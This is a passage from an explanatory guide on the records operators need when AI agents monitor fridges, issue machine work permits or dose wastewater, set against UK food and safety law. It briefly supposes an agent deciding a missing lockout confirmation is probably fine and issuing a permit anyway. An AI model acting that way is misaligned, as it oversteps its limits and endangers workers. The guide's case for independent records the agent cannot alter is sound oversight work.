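| Correction | What happened to the food, machine or waste water | The person who did the work | During the same shift | The court may infer that the danger continued |
| Review | The cause, and what managers changed | A named manager | Within days | A second failure will look foreseeable |

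Article 5 also requires a food business to review its procedure whenever it modifies the product, the process or any step. Replacing the model that checks the fridges is arguably such a modification. If so, the business must carry out a review, and a prosecutor could compare the date of the review with the date of the replacement.

Several rows also match good practice for agents in general. A statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The report's ten principles include auditability, validated deployment, interruptibility and human oversight. An operator could cite them as an outside standard, but according to the report, the practices and evidence behind them vary considerably in maturity.

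### The 8°C limit and its exceptions

*The Food Safety and Hygiene (England) Regulations 2013, Schedule 4* makes it an offence to keep food above 8°C on food premises if the food is likely to support the growth of dangerous microbes or the formation of toxins. The same limit applies in Wales and Northern Ireland, but Scottish law sets no exact temperature for chilled food.

The Food Standards Agency's *Guidance on Temperature Control Legislation in the United Kingdom* (2016) explains that the limit applies to the food, not the air around it, so an air reading of 9°C is not an offence in itself, and one of 7°C does not prove that a tray of chicken put away hot has cooled. The government's *Food hygiene for businesses* advises setting the fridge to 5°C or below, which leaves a margin below the limit.

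Some food is exempt, including food that is safe at room temperature throughout its shelf life, sealed cans, cheese that is still ripening, and raw food that proper cooking will make fit to eat. The schedule doesn't apply on ships or aircraft, or to operations covered by the separate hygiene rules for products of animal origin. In other cases, the accused has a defence if it can prove one of the following:

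- The business that made or prepared the food had recommended a higher temperature for a stated shelf life, and the accused kept to both. A sound scientific assessment must support the recommendation.
- The food was out for service or on display for less than four hours, and had not been out before.
- The food was moving between a vehicle and the premises, or was warm for an unavoidable reason such as handling, defrosting or a temporary breakdown. The period must have been limited and consistent with food safety.

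A broken fridge comes under the last of these defences, which doesn't specify a number of hours. The agency's guidance says that a single period of up to two hours is "unlikely to be questioned", and that a longer one may need a justification and a hazard analysis. The Food Standards Agency's *Chilled Storage and Displaying Chilled Food* tells caterers to throw away food that has gone unchilled for more than four hours, and to ask the council for advice if they don't know how long a fridge has been broken.

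These differences can mislead an agent. *Food hygiene for businesses* says that chilled food can stay out of the fridge for up to four hours. An agent that took its rule from that sentence would apply the law's allowance for buffets to food in a broken fridge. The record of limits should name the provision each figure comes from and the manager who checked it.

The general due diligence defence in *The Food Safety and Hygiene (England) Regulations 2013, Section 12* (2013) also covers the temperature offence. The easier route for sellers that did not prepare the food does not cover it, because that route is limited to offences such as placing unsafe food on the market. A shop that let a bought-in pie get too warm must therefore prove the full defence or one of the special defences above.

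### One fridge, thirty days and nine missing readings

Suppose a kitchen in England makes lunches for offices and keeps its cooked chicken in one fridge. A battery-powered sensor measures the air between the shelves every ten minutes. It stores each reading in its own memory and sends a copy to the harness, which logs it and passes it to the agent. The agent is supposed to raise an alarm if a reading is above 8°C. It also releases the chicken each morning.

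In April 2027 the sensor takes 30 × 24 × 6 = 4,320 readings. The log holds 4,311 of them, all at or below 8°C. The other nine, taken from 02:10 to 03:30 on 12 April, are only in the sensor's memory. All nine are above 8°C, and the highest is 10.9°C.

The agent raised no alarm because two faults coincided. The fridge's compressor stopped that night and later restarted by itself. Months earlier, the installer had typed the legal limit into the wrong box of the harness's settings, the one for the highest reading to accept. The harness therefore discarded everything above 8°C as a sensor error, and the agent never received the nine readings.

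With that setting, the log could never contain a breach, so its 4,311 good readings are no evidence that the fridge stayed cold. Holding the sensor in warm water and checking the log for the reading would have exposed the mistake before the system went into use.

Some fridges in food businesses run warm. For the Food Standards Agency's *Storing chilled foods at incorrect temperatures*, researchers put recording thermometers in the fridges of 29 businesses and analysed three days of readings from each. Eight fridges averaged more than 5°C, one of them more than 8°C, and the highest single reading was 15.6°C. The researchers saw no fridge or freezer alarm go off while filming. The sample was small, but a kitchen could hardly argue that a warm fridge was unforeseeable.

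In the first three versions of the case, the kitchen serves the chicken, customers fall ill, and the council prosecutes the kitchen for placing unsafe food on the market. In the fourth, the kitchen throws the chicken away. The table shows what the operator could prove about the fridge in each version.

| What the operator has | Did the fridge exceed 8°C? | For how long? | Did anyone act before lunch? |
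|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The agent's summary | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | No |
| (b) The sealed log alone | Cannot tell | If at all, for less than 100 minutes | No |
| (c) Both records, never compared | Yes | Between 80 and 100 minutes | No |
| (d) Both records, compared nightly | Yes | Between 80 and 100 minutes | Yes |

#### (a) The agent's summary

According to the April summary, every reading was within the limit, which is true of all 4,311 logged readings the agent received. But the summary is useless as evidence about the night of 12 April. If the kitchen deleted the log and the sensor has overwritten its memory, a court would have nothing to check the summary against.

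The missing data might make it harder for the council to prove the separate temperature offence, but it would not help the kitchen against the main charge. The council can use samples and witnesses to prove that the chicken was unsafe. The kitchen then has to prove that it took reasonable precautions, and its evidence is one sentence written by a model.

#### (b) The sealed log alone

Here the harness linked its entries in a hash chain, and another company stored the latest hash every night. The kitchen can therefore prove that nobody has altered any of the 4,311 entries since the hash covering it was stored. But Dai and colleagues found that such a chain still passes verification when the harness never wrote an entry.

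The sensor works to a timetable, so the kitchen can tell from a count of 4,311 readings instead of 4,320 that nine are missing. The fridge was at 7.6°C just before the gap, at 02:00, and 7.8°C just after it, at 03:40, although it normally runs at about 4°C. If the court accepts those two entries, any period above 8°C during the gap lasted less than 100 minutes.

That is within the two hours in the agency's guidance, but the kitchen cannot prove how warm the fridge became or why. It also has to explain why nobody noticed the gap. A monthly report might have said that the system logged 99.8% of readings and all of them complied. Both figures would be correct, but they would have hidden that night's problem.

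#### (c) Both records, never compared

With the sensor's memory, the kitchen can prove when the fridge was warm and what the highest air temperature was. If an engineer confirms that the compressor failed, the kitchen has a reasonable answer to a charge of keeping food above 8°C, because the breakdown was temporary and caused a single warm period of less than two hours. A food scientist could also use the readings to estimate whether the warm period made the chicken unsafe or the cooking was probably at fault.

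The second record is much less helpful in proving due diligence. Buying a sensor with its own memory was a sensible precaution, but diligence means keeping a precaution working. Nobody ever checked the sensor's stored readings, and the kitchen served the chicken hours after the sensor had recorded the problem.

The prosecutor may also suggest that somebody deleted the bad readings. If nine consecutive readings had vanished at a random time that month, the gap could have started at any of 4,312 points, so the chance of it matching the warm period exactly is 1 in 4,312. The kitchen needs the harness's saved settings to show that the cause was a mistake and not concealment, and it will still have to admit that the mistake had been there since installation.

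#### (d) Both records compared nightly

At 04:00 a separate program compares the sensor's memory with the log, looking for readings missing from the log and for log entries that the sensor never produced. It finds the nine readings and alerts the manager at 04:02. The manager replies at 04:20: "Holding everything in fridge 2. Will bin it at six." The harness then blocks the release of that food.

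At 06:10 the manager throws away 14 trays, photographs them and writes down their batch numbers. The next day an engineer repairs the compressor. The installer corrects the setting, checks the kitchen's other fridges for the same mistake, and repeats the warm-water test.

The chicken never reaches a customer, so the council has no case against the kitchen for placing it on the market. If the council prosecutes for the temperature alone, the kitchen can prove the breakdown, how long it lasted and a prompt response. The kitchen might have been entitled to keep the chicken, since the warm period was well under four hours. But the manager would have needed a temperature measurement from inside the trays to justify keeping it, and throwing it away is easier to defend.

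This version still has a weakness, because the alert went out 112 minutes after the first warm reading and a van that left at 03:45 would have taken the chicken. The kitchen should run the comparison each time before it releases food. It should also set an alarm in the sensor's own system, which doesn't depend on the harness. An inspector would probably ask why the kitchen had not already taken these steps.

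#### What the kitchen should claim

Zhao suggests that an operator fill in a worksheet before making a claim about an agent. The worksheet has spaces for the four elements of an auditable claim and for what no record can settle. If the kitchen claimed that every reading in April was at or below 8°C, an auditor would have to call the claim undecidable in versions (a) and (b) and contradicted in (c) and (d). Judged by that claim, the kitchen with the best records looks worse than the one with only a summary.

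The claim is poor because the law doesn't require a fridge that never fails. A better claim would be that a named manager learned of every warm period within two hours, and that no affected food left before the manager had decided what to do with it. In version (d), the sensor's memory, the messaging company's record and the record of discarded trays all support this. The worksheet should list the temperature inside the chicken as something these records can't establish.

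### An agent that issues work permits

Many factories use a written permit for dangerous jobs such as clearing a jam inside a machine. It names the workers, the machine, the task, the hours and the power supplies that someone must switch off and lock first. Suppose a packing plant in England lets an agent issue these permits, and a fitter needs to reach into conveyor 3 while conveyor 4 keeps running beside it.

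The records have to match before the agent issues the permit. A restarted conveyor can injure the fitter within a second, so a nightly comparison would come too late. If a record is missing, the machine must stay off. The harness should enforce that rule, so that the agent cannot decide a missing confirmation is probably all right and issue the permit anyway.

The second record has to show the state of the machine, not just the command the agent sent. Suppose an electrician moved conveyor 3 from breaker 3 to breaker 7 in March and nobody updated the plan. The agent asks for breaker 3 to be switched off, the breaker reports that it is off, and a worker locks it. The electronic records all agree, but the conveyor still has power. Workers would discover the mistake only by pressing the conveyor's start button to see whether it moved. The permit should require that test and record who did it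 and when.

As with the release of a warm tray, a system the agent cannot write to should hold the approval. In Zhao's email example, an email breaches the firm's policy if the user confirmed it only in the agent's chat window, and a supervisor's tap on "confirm" would be no better. The approval should name the fitter, the conveyor, the locked breakers and the finishing time. If the fitter then has to work on conveyor 4, the supervisor must approve a new permit.

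A separate record should show that each worker signed off in person and removed their own lock before the power was restored. The agent shouldn't rely on a door sensor to infer that everybody has left, because the sensor may have counted one person twice. If the job runs past the end of a shift, the new supervisor should accept the open permit by name.

The legal test also changes which records matter most. At a due diligence event reported by IFST, a British professional body for food scientists, a law firm speaker contrasted the food defence with the duty to do what is "reasonably practicable" for safety at work. Under that duty, a business can weigh the risk against the time, trouble and physical difficulty of a precaution. So the record of rejected alternatives is central, because it should show why the plant did not stop conveyor 4 for twenty minutes.

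The plant would also have to explain why an agent issued the permit. A trained person could have checked and signed it in a few minutes, and a busy plant might need only twenty permits a day. The plant would be in a stronger position if the agent prepared each permit and looked for conflicts with other jobs, and a person at the machine issued it. The agent's record would then show a check made in addition to the person's.

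### An agent that doses chemicals before discharge

Suppose a metal-finishing factory in the United States treats its wastewater before sending it to a public treatment works. An AI agent adds acid or alkali until the water reaches a neutral pH of 7. Each whole step on the pH scale is a tenfold change in acidity.

Unlike the fridge sensor, which only measured temperature, the agent at the factory acts on its probe's readings, and this can hide an error. If the probe reads one pH unit too high, the agent will add acid until the display shows 7.0, but the water will really be at 6.0. The log will look perfect for as long as the fault lasts, because the agent will keep the display at 7.0. A copy of the log on another company's server would be equally wrong.

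The factory therefore needs a second probe near the outlet, with no connection to the agent's dosing. A separate program should compare the two probes continuously and close the outlet if their readings differ by more than a set amount. The factory also needs a tank to hold the waste water when the outlet closes, since it cannot call back water it has released. Staff should clean and calibrate the probes on different days, so that one mistake does not affect both.

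Zhao points out that a current internet draft on agent identity requires an audit record to name the requested action but not the details that determine what the action does. For a dosing pump, "dose tank 2" would meet that minimum. A useful entry must also give the chemical, its strength and the volume.

Even that proves only what the agent ordered. Suppose it orders 48 doses of 5 litres in a week, 240 litres in total, and the pump's controller replies "done" each time. If the level in the storage tank shows that only 190 litres left it, the pump may have been drawing in air, even though every command has a matching reply. The factory already has invoices and records of tank levels, and the agent does not write them.

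Whether the American upset defence applies then depends on the cause. Besides operational error, the regulation that FindLaw reproduces excludes breaches to the extent that poor design, inadequate treatment facilities or a lack of preventive maintenance caused them. A breach caused by a pump that failed despite good maintenance might qualify, but one caused by an agent that kept ordering doses for three days while the tank level failed to fall probably would not. To show which happened, the factory needs the versions in force, everything the model received and the maintenance file.

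The factory must limit its production or discharges when treatment fails, and this duty expressly covers a loss of power. One power cut could stop the pump, the agent and the log, so the outlet valve should close by itself when the power goes, and the second probe should have a battery and its own memory.

The factory should also keep its records after the regulator seems satisfied. Officials are expected to review a claim of upset, but their decision at that stage isn't final. A court can rule on the claim only if somebody brings an enforcement action, perhaps years later.

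In England, due diligence is no defence to breaching a discharge permit, so the same records would mainly help the operator stop the discharge sooner and argue for a lower penalty.

### What the records cost

A small kitchen can compare the agent's records with a paper diary. Oldham Council's *Safer food better business* estimates that a business needs about five hours to work through the Food Standards Agency's pack, then one minute a day for the diary. That is about eleven hours in the first year and six hours a year after that.

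Storing sensor readings costs almost nothing. At 200 bytes each, 4,320 readings take up less than a megabyte. Twelve sensors would fill less than 400 megabytes in three years, which fits on a cheap memory card. Saving everything the model receives and produces takes more space, but this is seldom a serious expense for one kitchen.

People's time costs more. If a manager spends five minutes a day on missing readings, alarms and tests, they add up to about 30 hours a year, five times as long as the diary takes. The kitchen also has to pay for calibration, tests after each update and someone to answer alarms at night. A business that expects an agent to save staff time should subtract these hours from the expected saving.

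At the IFST event, a law professor asked how long businesses should store their data, in what format and at what cost. Format can affect cost. If only the supplier's software can open the log, the kitchen may have to keep paying for that software until the deadline for a prosecution has passed. The kitchen should export the records regularly in a plain format and check that somebody can read them.

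### The privacy of recorded workers

Many of these records, unlike fridge temperatures, reveal something about individual people. An escalation record shows how quickly a manager woke up, and a permit shows where a fitter was and for how long. Together, they can add up to a detailed account of a person's working life, which isn't needed for a food prosecution.

Cameras in the Food Standards Agency's study of kitchens recorded food businesses leaving a fridge door open on 102 occasions, for 43 seconds on average and nearly five minutes at most. Staff did not realise they were doing it. A kitchen has good reason to log how long the door was open, since that helps explain a warm reading. It rarely needs to know who opened the door, and a door sensor can record the time without a camera.

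Zhao recommends that the second record keep only the fields needed to judge the claim, with limits on who can read it and for how long. For the fridge, those fields are the sensor's number, the reading, the time and a serial number. An approval has to identify a person, but the daily log can use a staff code, with the list of names stored separately. Everybody near the machine must be able to see from the work permit who is inside, so the business can restrict access to the permit only once the job is finished.

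A business should also decide whether it will use these records to discipline staff, and tell them before it starts. If cooks expect a reprimand for every open door, they may prop the sensor shut or stop reporting faults, which would make the records less reliable. The records can also protect workers, for example by showing that a cook warned a manager about a fridge and the manager overruled the cook.

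### What a small business could leave out

The Food Standards Agency's *The Food Safety Act 1990* (2009), a guide to the law for businesses throughout Great Britain, says that a small business might not have to take the precautions expected of a major retailer. The agency's *Safer Food Better Business for Caterers* says caterers do not need lots of daily records. They must keep the completed pack, its daily diary and a record of the food they buy. Invoices are usually enough for the purchase record. Caterers also review the diary every four weeks for recurring problems.

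A café with two fridges could reasonably omit the hash chain, the model's working notes and any outside audit of the agent. Its hazard analysis can be the completed pack plus a page on what the agent does, who answers its alarms, which precautions the owner considered and rejected, and what staff should do when the agent is offline. The review after a fault can be a few lines in the diary.

The café should keep the second record, because nothing else on the list would have revealed the nine readings and a separate sensor with its own memory and alarm, which is all it needs, costs little. Comparing the records only at the four-weekly review would save effort but come too late. The agency advises keeping high-risk ready-to-eat food for no more than three days, so customers would have eaten the chicken weeks before the review. A program can compare the records every morning, and the owner can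 sign the diary after reading the result.

Before buying an agent, the owner should ask the supplier who writes each record and whether the café can get a copy. A supplier that cannot answer these questions is a poor choice for a business that may have to defend itself in court. The owner should also ask to be told about updates, and should repeat the warm-water test after each one.

The easiest way to need fewer records is to give the agent less to do. If it only reads the sensors and sends alarms, the café needs no record of what the agent released, ordered or approved, because people still do those things. The café could also replace the agent with a paper diary and a thermometer with an alarm. That alarm would have gone off at ten past two, and many inspectors would accept this arrangement.
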